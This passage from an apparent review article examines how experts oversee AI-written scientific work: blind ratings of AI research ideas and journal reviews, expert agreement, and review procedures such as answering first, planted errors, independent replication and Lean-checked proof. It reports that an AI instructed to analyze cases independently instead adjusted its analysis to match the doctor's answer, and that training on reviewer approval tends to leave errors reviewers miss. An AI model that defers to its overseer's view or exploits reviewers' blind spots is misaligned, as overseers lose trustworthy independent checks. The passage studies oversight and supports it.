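The studies also measured different things. Ma and colleagues' experts broke the task into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, which can expose a circular definition. But these habits may not keep an analyst from adopting the agent's preference between two sound methods. In the farm analysis, the analyst could check every line of code, confirm that yield per hectare was a reasonable measure, and never wonder why the agent had suggested it. Ma and colleagues did not randomize the agent's preferences, so their results can't show whether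 the careful experts would have resisted them.

Time may also matter. The experts who scrutinized the agent most closely left most of their task undone, while Herdagdelen and colleagues' analysts had to submit an estimate and a recommendation. An expert with an hour to finish will sensibly look for mistakes before reconsidering choices that already seem sound. If this explains the results, extra time should first help experts catch errors and only later make them independent of the agent's preferences. Researchers could test this by repeating the farm trial with different deadlines and planting a few errors in the agent's work.

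### What scientists want to check

Interviews with scientists suggest that many already intend to check an agent's work. The AI institute Ai2 interviewed 17 people in the natural, applied and social sciences for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*. They welcomed help with time-consuming work such as processing data, writing code and documenting experiments. Several said they compared AI answers with the original publications because they worried about subtle mistakes in confident responses.

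Ai2 grouped the scientists' requirements for trusting an agent under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Some of these concerns go beyond whether the final answer is correct. For example, the scientists worried that a tool might reinforce a favored hypothesis by finding only studies that supported it. Ai2 suggests testing whether agents overlook contradictory evidence when they review the literature. A similar test for data analysis could check whether an agent mentions defensible alternatives to the method it chooses.

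Some interviewees also wanted to protect their own skills. An early-career biologist limited AI use while learning techniques they hoped to teach future students. Another researcher questioned whether a correct result was enough if the person who produced it had learned nothing.

Ai2 recruited only 17 scientists, through a network from its earlier survey work, so they can't represent scientists in general. The interviews also record what the scientists intend to do, and they may act differently under a deadline. Ma and colleagues' novices expected to be more involved than they were, and the farm analysts could explain their choices without recognizing how much depended on which case they had heard. A scientist who checks every citation an agent provides could still miss the agent's influence on the research question, the measure or the comparison group, because those choices may never appear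 as claims to verify.

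## Scientists' ratings of AI-written reviews, ideas and proposals

The analysts in the farm trial knew they were working with an AI, so its reputation may have made its arguments more convincing. Blind rating rules this out, because experts who don't know who wrote something can't give it a high score out of trust in the author. To measure the effect of reputation itself, an experimenter can show the same work to two groups and tell only one of them that an AI wrote it, much as Khojah and colleagues did with labels on code. If the work scores 7 out of 10 with the label and 6 without it, the label raised the score by one point.

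A blind rating can still be wrong, because experts may mistake features such as a bold claim or a detailed plan for quality. To learn whether highly rated work is good, researchers need other evidence, such as what happens when someone carries out the idea.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Some wrote research ideas, and others rated these and a language model's ideas without knowing which were which. A language model had put all the ideas into the same writing style, so better prose was unlikely to explain a difference in ratings. The AI's ideas averaged 5.6 for novelty on a ten-point scale, while the researchers' ideas averaged 4.8. The AI's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility.

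Since the ratings were blind, the AI's reputation can't explain its lead. The comparison may have been a little unfair to the researchers, though, because most of them came up with their idea specifically for the study and may have had better ones they didn't submit.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers tested whether the ideas worked. They randomly assigned 43 experts to carry out either an AI's idea or a person's. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper about it, which other experts then reviewed blind. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

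Adventurous ideas may fail more often, which could explain the larger fall in effectiveness. It doesn't explain the larger fall in novelty, because running an experiment doesn't make an idea less new. The first reviewers may have overrated the novelty of the AI's ideas when they had only a plan to read. Or the experts may have had to simplify the AI's ideas to make them work, so the second group of reviewers saw something more ordinary.

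Novelty is hard to judge because reviewers can compare an idea only with work they know or can find. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to check 50 AI-written research documents specifically for copying. The experts concluded that 24 percent of the documents paraphrased the method of an existing paper or borrowed heavily from one, without credit. An ordinary reviewer, who assumes that authors cite their sources, could easily rate such a document as original.

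The instructions given to the experts may have made them quicker to see copying, and they did not examine human-written documents in the same way. The 24 percent figure is therefore not evidence that AI copies more than people do. But it does show that experts can find copying when they look for it, so reviewers who miss it don't necessarily lack the skill.

A newer comparison was less favorable to AI. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares papers that researchers published in 2026 with more than 90,000 proposals that six language models wrote in the same four areas, using the research literature available in 2025. In blind review, experts rated the AI proposals below the papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. The experts evidently did not judge the proposals on presentation alone. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which is evidence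 against the models having found good directions that people overlooked.

This result is compatible with the AI's early lead in the 2024 study, because that study compared the AI's ideas with untested ones, while published papers come from ideas that someone considered worth finishing. "Expected success" is also a forecast, and the follow-up study showed that experts' forecasts can be wrong.

### Reviews of Nature-family papers

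Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to assess AI-written reviews of scientific papers. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, and split the reviews into 2,960 criticisms. Some came from the journals' reviewers and the rest from agents built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The agents could read the manuscript, its supplementary files and any submitted code. They wrote reviews themselves, unlike critic models, which help a human reviewer.

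The scientists worked in the subfields of the papers they assessed, and about half were faculty members. They spent 469 hours deciding whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also chose the best and worst human reviewers for each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Average significance of correct criticisms, out of 2 | Correct, significant and well supported |
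|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92% | 1.39 | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 1.61 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 1.53 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 1.56 | 50% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79% | 1.30 | 36% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 did significantly better than the top-rated human, and the other two models did about as well as the human.

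The combined measure favors the AI reviewers, because Kim and colleagues told them to list at most five major problems. Human reviewers raised about nine points on average, including the small corrections that a careful review should contain. The scientists gave full marks to 544 criticisms from the top-rated humans and 259 from GPT-5.2. These totals count some criticisms twice, because two scientists rated them. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human reviewer about 49 percent of the time, and that each of the other models did so just over 30 percent of the time.

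The scientists' comments explain some of these differences. Their most common criticism was that the AI reviewers didn't know what a field considers normal. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper because it came without some of the material an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. A physicist pointed out that the research center CERN keeps such material internally and that nobody expects authors to release it. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of air pollution had not corrected for a known bias, and the scientist replied with the line numbers where the paper described the correction.

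The AI reviewers did best at checking statistics and reading code, which human reviewers often don't have time to do. One paper reported a wireless health sensor that took up to 800 readings per second. Gemini 3.0 Pro found that the submitted code paused for half a second between readings, which would allow only about two readings per second. The scientist who assessed this criticism also read the code and found a note from the authors that seemed to confirm the problem. If the authors had used the submitted code, the paper's main data could not have come from the wireless device it described.

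The scientists could tell which reviews were AI-written, because the rating sheets labeled them "AI Reviewer 1" to "AI Reviewer 3" and the reviews had a distinctive format. The ratings therefore reflect both the quality of the criticisms and the scientists' attitudes to AI. Those attitudes may have raised some ratings and lowered others. One scientist was impressed that an AI reviewer had read the code, while another wrote that a different AI reviewer looked like "a badly trained AI platform". We can't tell which effect was larger, because no second group rated the same criticisms without labels.

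### Criticisms the scientists could not check

Kim and colleagues told the scientists to mark a criticism as incorrect if they had even slight doubt about it. Some of the scientists' comments show that they did not always follow this rule.

One scientist accepted four AI criticisms of the same paper while admitting they were not an expert in the analysis. Three of the scientist's comments read "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique seems reasonable." Another scientist thought an AI reviewer seemed right about a program but had not read all the code. Judging a criticism by whether it sounds reasonable is close to deference, although these scientists at least read the argument and could have rejected a silly one.

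A third scientist used Claude to check four AI criticisms of a medical prediction model, explaining in one case that Claude "said the claim was correct". Claude Opus 4.5 had written one of the four criticisms. Another scientist, who named the relevant code file, found a different one only partly right.

When scientists were unsure, they could also side against the AI. One rejected its criticism of some code without running the code, writing, "I assume the authors did not make this mistake." This scientist was also deferring, but to the paper's human authors. A colleague gave a specific objection to the same criticism, so the rejection may well have been correct.

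Comments were optional, so these cases can't show how often the scientists accepted something they had not checked. Even a moderate rate would inflate the scores. If 80 percent of an AI's criticisms were correct, and scientists accepted a quarter of them unchecked and judged the rest perfectly, they would mark 85 percent as correct, which is close to what the AI reviewers scored. The true accuracy of the AI reviewers could therefore be somewhat lower than the table's figures. The same is true of the human reviewers if the scientists accepted their criticisms unchecked as often.

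Asking Claude for help was a reasonable way to check. When Kim and colleagues had AI models repeat the scientists' task, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the first scientist 88 percent of the time about whether an AI criticism was correct, as often as a second scientist did. But pairs of models gave a criticism the same significance rating 85 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for pairs of scientists, so here too a second AI's approval may be weaker evidence than a second person's.

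### How often two experts agree

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist assessed the same 908 criticisms. The two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 86 percent of the time. They would have agreed about 80 percent of the time by chance, because they marked nearly nine in ten criticisms as correct.

The scientists agreed much less about criticisms that at least one of them thought were wrong. At least one scientist rejected 165 of the 908 criticisms, but both rejected only 36. When one scientist marked a criticism as incorrect, the other agreed just 36 percent of the time. This matters for oversight because an overseer's main job is to find errors. After Kim and colleagues corrected for chance agreement, the scientists agreed somewhat more on the AI criticisms than on the human ones, perhaps because the AI reviewers stated each claim and its evidence separately.

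In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied a task on which experts disagree even more. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to score them from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant the proposal resembled typical language-model output, and 5 meant it resembled one from a full-time safety researcher. Because the same AI system wrote every proposal, its reputation could not explain why a researcher preferred one to another.

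Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

| Preferences included | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
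| All | 53% | 49% |
| Only those held with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

Without filtering, researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance. Discussion helped only when the researchers were confident, and the 68 percent figure is based on only 65 comparisons. From recordings of the discussions, Baig and colleagues traced 23 percent of disagreements to different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, and 21 percent to different views of what makes research valuable. Another 17 percent arose because someone had misread the proposal, and 9 percent because someone did not know about earlier work. More careful reading could prevent the misreadings, but two competent researchers may never agree on whether an important project that will probably fail is better than a safe, modest one.

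A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal. They had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals, which supports this estimate. With more time, they might have misread less and found more of the earlier work. But expert ratings collected in bulk to train AI would probably be just as hurried.

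### Testing models against the experts' preferences

Baig and colleagues used these preferences to build a test of whether AI models can recognize the better proposal. They kept pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77 percent of the time. On the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, the researchers agreed 83 percent of the time.

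The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' choice 60 percent of the time. Most of the others, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the ranking is unreliable, though the gap between the best model and the researchers is more convincing.

Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, agreeing with the experts 69 percent of the time. That implies about 25 percent agreement on the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. On these pairs, models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, even though they were instructed not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' average score on these pairs rose by 17 points. An AI judge can therefore favor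 a proposal for following the prompt closely rather than for the quality of its research. If an AI with the same preference screened proposals for human experts, it would affect which ones they saw.

The 77 percent figure measures how researchers do on relatively clear cases. Baig and colleagues had good reason to leave out close calls, because a test needs reliable answers. But without them, the test provides little evidence of how researchers do on contested proposals, where a research group would most want advice.

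### What a perfect judge would score

When experts disagree, at least one of them must be wrong if there is a right answer. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each expert identifies it with probability q, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

Solving this for q gives the accuracy that each level of agreement implies. The approval gap from earlier is then the chance of choosing the better proposal minus the chance of choosing the worse one, or 2q − 1.

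| Agreement between two experts | Accuracy of each expert | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 0.24 |
| 68% | 80% | 0.60 |
| 77% | 87% | 0.73 |

If experts choose the better proposal 87 percent of the time, a judge who always chose it would agree with them only 87 percent of the time. An AI that agreed with them 95 percent of the time would have to be repeating some of their mistakes, yet it would score higher than the perfect judge if expert ratings were the standard. By the same calculation, Fable 5's true accuracy would be about 64 percent, slightly higher than its score, because the experts would be wrong in some of the cases where it disagreed with them.

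The approval gap is positive even at 53 percent agreement, so such ratings could still be useful for training if experts' errors are random. Combining opinions also helps, since a majority of 11 experts who are each right 62 percent of the time would be right about 80 percent of the time.

But the calculation overestimates the experts' accuracy if they make the same mistakes. If a method impresses every reviewer because none of them has read the paper it came from, they will all agree and their estimated accuracy will be high. Mathematicians can avoid some of this by having a computer check a proof, but no program can certify that a research proposal is good, so someone has to carry it out. In the follow-up to the research-idea study, carrying out 43 ideas took more than 4,300 hours, or over 100 hours each on average, while researchers in the TASTE study took about ten minutes to rate a proposal.

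## Review procedures meant to keep experts skeptical

Testing every AI proposal by carrying it out would take far too long, so most oversight will still depend on people's judgment. *Show me the evidence* (2026) sorts the methods for reducing overreliance into two groups. Some explain the AI or show how confident it is, so that users can decide when to trust it. Others make users weigh the evidence themselves. Explanations have a mixed record, partly because people may take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without examining its content. Most of the procedures researchers have proposed for keeping reviewers skeptical therefore either try to make them think or check whether they did.

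### Recording a verdict before seeing the AI's

In commit-first review, the overseer studies the material and records a verdict, then sees the AI's verdict and decides whether to revise. The AI's verdict can't anchor the overseer's first one, and a disagreement gives the overseer a reason to look again. The organization can later use these records to count how often its reviewers gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

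Much of the later work on this procedure goes back to *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), although a few earlier experiments had also asked people to answer first. Buçinca and her colleagues showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked which ingredient had the most carbohydrates and what could replace it. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them.

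When the AI was wrong, participants followed its suggestion 64 percent of the time if they saw it immediately and 48 percent of the time across the three slower designs, which did not differ detectably from one another. On these questions, people with no AI chose the right ingredient 49 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent in the slower designs and 8 percent among those who saw the suggestion immediately. The slower designs therefore removed a little less than half of the harm, but they didn't improve accuracy over all the questions. Participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which matters if reviewers can skip a step they dislike.

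Those participants were laypeople. Three later experiments tested the procedure on doctors or veterinarians, with conflicting results.

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own answers. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71 percent of the time and the second group 65 percent. The second group agreed with the AI less often, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5 percent of those that conflicted with the AI's. They took no longer than the first group, but they found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The order made little difference for life-threatening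 findings, perhaps because the radiologists were already thinking hard about those.

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports an experiment in which physicians made the most accurate diagnoses when they saw the AI's advice after making their own first diagnosis. They were also better at telling right advice from wrong when they worked in this order. The physicians thought aloud as they worked, and the transcripts suggested that those who made their own diagnosis first read the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning.

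*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians who saw an AI's analysis before giving their own answer with physicians who answered first, and found little difference overall. Seventy physicians worked through written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent and those who answered first scored 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians who saw the analysis first did significantly better, by about nine points, at choosing the final diagnosis and next steps. They were also about a minute faster per case, though this could be due to chance. Physicians scored 75 percent before they had any AI help, and the AI alone scored 87 or 90 percent (the paper gives conflicting figures). When the AI is this accurate, a procedure that protects physicians' own opinions can catch few AI errors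 and can preserve many of the physicians' mistakes.

The form of the AI's reply may explain why the veterinary radiologists rarely revised their answers while the physicians often did. The radiologists saw only a flag and a confidence score. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' study read a written comparison of their answer with the AI's, including criticism of both, and their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Committing to an answer seems to help most when the reviewer then gets something specific to check.

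Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the AI was deferring to the doctor. They had instructed it to analyze each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it was adjusting its analysis to match. An AI that has seen the reviewer's verdict can't give an independent second opinion, so in a commit-first system the AI should give its verdict before it receives the reviewer's.

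Reviewers who record a verdict before seeing the AI's answer are also more likely to abandon it when they are less confident in it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants answered first and then saw an AI's conflicting answer. They switched to the AI's answer 82 percent of the time when they were least confident and 36 percent of the time when they were most confident. Radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and sometimes because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some experiments even found more automation bias when a system forced people to think first.

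The main drawback is that the overseer has to do all or much of the task. This is practical for an X-ray that takes three minutes to read, but it defeats the purpose of delegating a two-week analysis. A reviewer could instead commit only to the choices that matter most. The analysts in the farm trial, for example, could have written down how they would measure productivity before using the agent. That might not have been enough, since analysts who had already taken a side often switched when the agent disagreed.

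### Hiding the AI's view or identity

Commit-first review hides the AI's verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own, but a stricter procedure never shows it to the reviewer. The AI might supply evidence, calculations and relevant passages without a conclusion, and someone else would then compare the reviewer's verdict with the AI's. The reviewer would have no AI verdict to defer to, although an AI that favors one conclusion could still select evidence that supports it.

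An organization can also show reviewers the whole output but hide that an AI produced it. This should help if reviewers approve work because of the AI's reputation, but the evidence that they do is weak, at least when the AI is unfamiliar. Labels naming an AI as the author had no clear effect on whether developers accepted code, and physicians followed wrong advice about equally often whether the label named an AI or a human expert.

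Hiding whether an opinion came from an AI can even remove a useful warning. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined mammograms read first by either an AI or a person, then by a second reader. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly marked. They may have been more suspicious of the AI, or its mistakes may have been easier to recognize. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI went first, at 81 percent compared with 85 percent, because the AI raised more false alarms.

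A reviewer who knows that an AI wrote a program can look for the mistakes AIs tend to make, and the students who knew that Copilot had written their code repaired it better. For expert reviewers, hiding the AI's conclusion therefore seems more promising than hiding its identity. Hiding its identity also may not work for long, since people who read a lot of AI writing learn to recognize it.

### Asking for the strongest case for each option

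An AI can leave out alternatives to its recommendation without saying anything false. To prevent this, an organization can require it to list the defensible options and make the best case for each before, or instead of, recommending one. The reviewer then has to compare arguments instead of only checking one for flaws.

Requiring a model to argue for both answers is a small version of debate, and as with debate, most of the evidence for it comes from lay judges. Lay participants found a model less persuasive when it argued for both answers, but they were not clearly more accurate. No one has repeated the farm trial with an agent that had to argue for both options, which would be the most direct test on experts.

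Having the AI argue for each option gives the reviewer more to read, and on questions with a right answer, it presents the reviewer with a well-written argument for a wrong one. It is better suited to choosing between goals such as yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost than to determining whether a program crashes. An AI can also make both cases as asked but argue one much better than the other. Randomizing which option the AI favors, as in the farm trial, would reveal this.

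### Requiring written reasons

Reviewers who must write a reason for accepting each suggestion can't approve a whole list with one click, and they may notice when they don't have a reason. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested this in *Think Before You Accept* with 129 students in a university data science course. The students wrote short proposals for analyzing educational data, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight revisions to each. Four suggestions were sound, and the other four each contained a deliberate flaw: an invented theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, a faulty inference, or a structure unsuited to a proposal. All the students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, but only half of them had to give reasons.

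Students who gave reasons accepted 41 percent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65 percent for the others. They accepted slightly more of the sound ones, 86 percent compared with 81, though that difference could be due to chance. This is the best result for any of these procedures because the students became better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, rather than simply rejecting more.

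Students who wrote reasons also took more than twice as long. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, the median time was about five minutes with reasons and two minutes without. The experiment had no group that spent the extra time without writing, so the delay alone may have produced some of the benefit. Many of the reasons had little substance. Students who accepted flawed suggestions often wrote something like "stronger evidence" or "worth adding", and some pasted the same sentence into several boxes. Students were best at explaining what was wrong with the faulty inference, which they could recognize from the suggestion itself.

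No comparable study has tested the procedure on experts. They know more, so they should find it easier to give a real reason, but they are also better at producing a merely plausible one. The farm analysts fluently justified their choices with arguments they had taken from the agent. It might be better to require reviewers to name the check they performed, or an observation that would have led them to reject the output, because they can't do either by repeating the AI's argument.

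### An AI that sometimes withholds advice

Developers can also build an AI that withholds advice on some questions, such as those it is likely to get wrong. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. The 455 participants each made eight personal finance decisions, each time choosing an answer before seeing any advice. One group received advice on every decision. For the other group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random, and the instructions described the AI as deliberately selective.

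On the last two decisions, where everyone received advice, the effect of the AI having sometimes withheld advice earlier depended on how expert people thought they were. Among the 115 who rated their financial skill highest, 53 percent switched to the AI's recommendation if it had sometimes given no advice, compared with 38 percent if it had always given advice. Among the rest, the rates were 68 and 73 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. These self-rated experts had no credentials, and their actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to the missing advice.

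The procedure thus made confident people less skeptical, which was an improvement in this experiment because all the advice was right. Confident participants who received constant advice became less willing to take it. When their own first answer was wrong, they accepted 57 percent of recommendations early on and 41 percent later. The silences prevented this decline, apparently because repeatedly weighing advice is tiring. Confident participants who had experienced silences rated the mental effort about a fifth lower.

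An AI that withheld advice when unsure would give wrong advice less often. But people who learned this would have good reason to trust the remaining advice more, and so might miss the errors the AI makes confidently. Wolczynski and colleagues included no wrong advice, so their results can't show how large this risk is. People would also lose any good advice that the AI withheld.

### Paying people to be right

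If people defer because checking takes effort, a reward for accuracy should make checking worthwhile. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 online participants. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, because their AI nearly always got these wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

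Participants almost stopped answering "I don't know" when they had access to the AI. In the experiment that also measured confidence, unpaid participants without the AI were right 28 percent of the time and reported an average confidence of 30 out of 100. With the AI, they were right 10 percent of the time and reported an average confidence of 76.

Three of the experiments offered some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Among people with access to AI, payment raised accuracy from 7–11 percent to 14–17 percent, recovering about a third of the accuracy they had lost. In the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, payment raised the share of questions that people declined to answer from 1 to 7 percent, while people without AI declined more than a third. When participants could choose whether to ask the AI, those who could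 earn money asked it somewhat less often.

The stakes were tiny, and larger ones might have more effect. The participants were also laypeople answering questions they mostly couldn't have answered alone. Experts have more to gain from checking because they are more likely to find the error. But the AI was nearly always wrong, so ignoring it was usually the right way to earn the money. Paying for accuracy gives people much less reason to resist an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, since they would earn nearly the full reward by accepting every answer.

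An organization can pay reviewers for accuracy only if it eventually learns which of their verdicts were right. In AI oversight, it often won't find out unless it planted some of the errors itself.

### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that an organization hides among the outputs its reviewers are checking. The organization counts how many of these errors the reviewers catch, then removes the rest before anyone uses the work.

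Suppose a team plants 40 errors in a large batch of AI-written analyses. The reviewers catch 22 of them, or 55 percent, and also find 11 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the batch contained about 20 real errors (11 ÷ 0.55), and the reviewers missed about nine.

Forty planted errors are a small sample, so the catch rate is uncertain. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 40 to 69 percent, so the estimated number of real errors also has a wide range.

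| Share of errors caught | Estimated real errors | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 16 | 5 |
| 55% | 20 | 9 |
| 40% | 28 | 17 |

The true range is a little wider, because the reviewers may also have been lucky or unlucky with the real errors. Planting 160 errors would make the interval for the catch rate about half as wide, but creating, tracking and removing them would take four times as much work.

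The estimate assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to spot. If the reviewers catch 55 percent of the planted errors but only 25 percent of the real ones, then the 11 real errors they found come from a total of 44, and they missed 33 rather than the estimated nine. The team would have seriously overestimated how well its reviewers catch real errors.

Subtle AI errors could easily break the assumption in this direction. People who plant errors usually choose kinds they already know how to recognize, such as a wrong sign, unit or reference. Training on reviewers' approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss. Some of the worst mistakes also have no single location. It is easy to plant a wrong number in a table but hard to plant an unsuitable assumption that shapes the whole analysis and looks natural throughout.

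It would help to plant errors that earlier reviewers missed, and to require that each one first get past some other check, as with the bugs inserted to train CriticGPT. Even then, the collection would include only mistakes that someone eventually found. The catch rate is therefore best read as an upper limit on how well reviewers catch subtle errors, and is most useful for detecting drops in their performance.

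Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert. People seem to check a system less when it is consistently accurate, and planted errors give them more mistakes to find without making the system itself less accurate. They also give reviewers feedback that ordinary work rarely provides. Researchers have often used wrong suggestions to measure how much doctors rely on AI, but those experiments did not test whether planting errors regularly for months keeps experts skeptical.

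An easier way to monitor reviewers is to track how often they agree with the AI. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a feasibility study that did this with radiographers and senior trainee radiologists, who read 18 chest X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. A steady rise in agreement would be a reason to investigate, but the readers could have learned from the AI rather than become complacent. Planting errors can distinguish the two, since only complacent readers should catch fewer of them.

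### Running the work and repeating it

Some procedures reduce the judgment that oversight requires. The simplest is to run the AI's work on a case where the answer is known. In the fly laboratory, a test video in which the fly moves at frame 100 would expose the one-frame shift in the labels, even if the person running the test didn't suspect that bug. An analyst can also invent data in which a program raises yields by 5 percent and check whether the AI's code recovers that figure.

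Someone still has to choose the test cases, and the code may fail on a case nobody tried. This risk is greater when the same AI writes both the code and the tests, because a misunderstanding of the task can appear in both. Running a program also can't show whether it measures the right thing.

Independent replication can catch some of those mistakes. The organization gives a second model the original question and data but not the first model's analysis, then compares the results. A person has to examine only the disagreements, which saves a lot of time if they are rare.

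Comparing two models' analyses to catch mistakes depends on the models making different errors. Suppose each model is wrong in 10 percent of analyses. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 1 percent. But if the second model is wrong in half of the cases where the first is, both will be wrong in 5 percent. When both give the same wrong answer, the comparison will not alert the reviewer.

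Even models from different companies often share errors, so a team may need to make the second analysis more independent by requiring a different method or data source. Two sound methods can give different estimates, so some of the resulting disagreements won't reflect errors. For judgment calls, these disagreements are still useful because they show the reviewer that the result depends on the choice of method.

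### A proof that nobody had to judge

Formal proof is the most complete way to remove human judgment. A mathematician or an AI writes the argument in a language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. The result doesn't depend on how elegant the argument is or who wrote it.

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A referee reading 100 pages a day would need almost seven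 years to finish.

Computers checked it in about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof met four conditions, which correspond to questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier:

- The formal statement is a correct version of the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
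- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- The proof is valid according to several checkers, some of them written by other people in other programming languages.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check on university computers confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms and no extra assumptions. A second kernel, written independently of Lean's own, checked nearly 1.5 million declarations without finding an error.

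This oversight succeeded without anyone having to trust Claude, even though no human reviewer could have read the work. Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them, much as independent replication guards against one model's errors. The checkers have an advantage over a second AI because each applies fixed rules that people have examined and can't be swayed by a persuasive argument.

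People still have to check the first condition, because Lean can't verify that a formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. That check was fairly easy here because the statement is short and was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Alpöge and Claude therefore could not choose a convenient version.

Most tasks don't come with such a statement. Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts a list, with a proof that it works, but the formal requirement is only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The missing condition is that the output must contain the same items as the input. The reviewer now has to check the requirement instead of the program. The requirement is usually much shorter, but a serious omission in it can be hard to notice.

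People also have to judge whether a result matters, and they may want to understand it. Torres notes that the checks established the Riemann hypothesis without explaining the proof. Rubinstein began a readable guide with help from several AI models, but its 265-page second version still rested on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove. For oversight, knowing that a result is correct without understanding it is enough if correctness is the only question, but not for a claim such as "this model has no hidden objective", which nobody yet knows how to state formally.

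### AI auditors that trust a tool's assurances

Where formal proof is impossible, developers often have an AI review the work first. The AI reviewer may defer to its own tools. In October 2026, *Trusting the Tool* reported 16,572 audits in which language models looked for security flaws in C and C++ functions. The models received notes from a program that analyzes code. Some notes were deliberately false, claiming either that a safety check was present when it was missing (a false assurance) or that it was missing when it was present (a false alarm).

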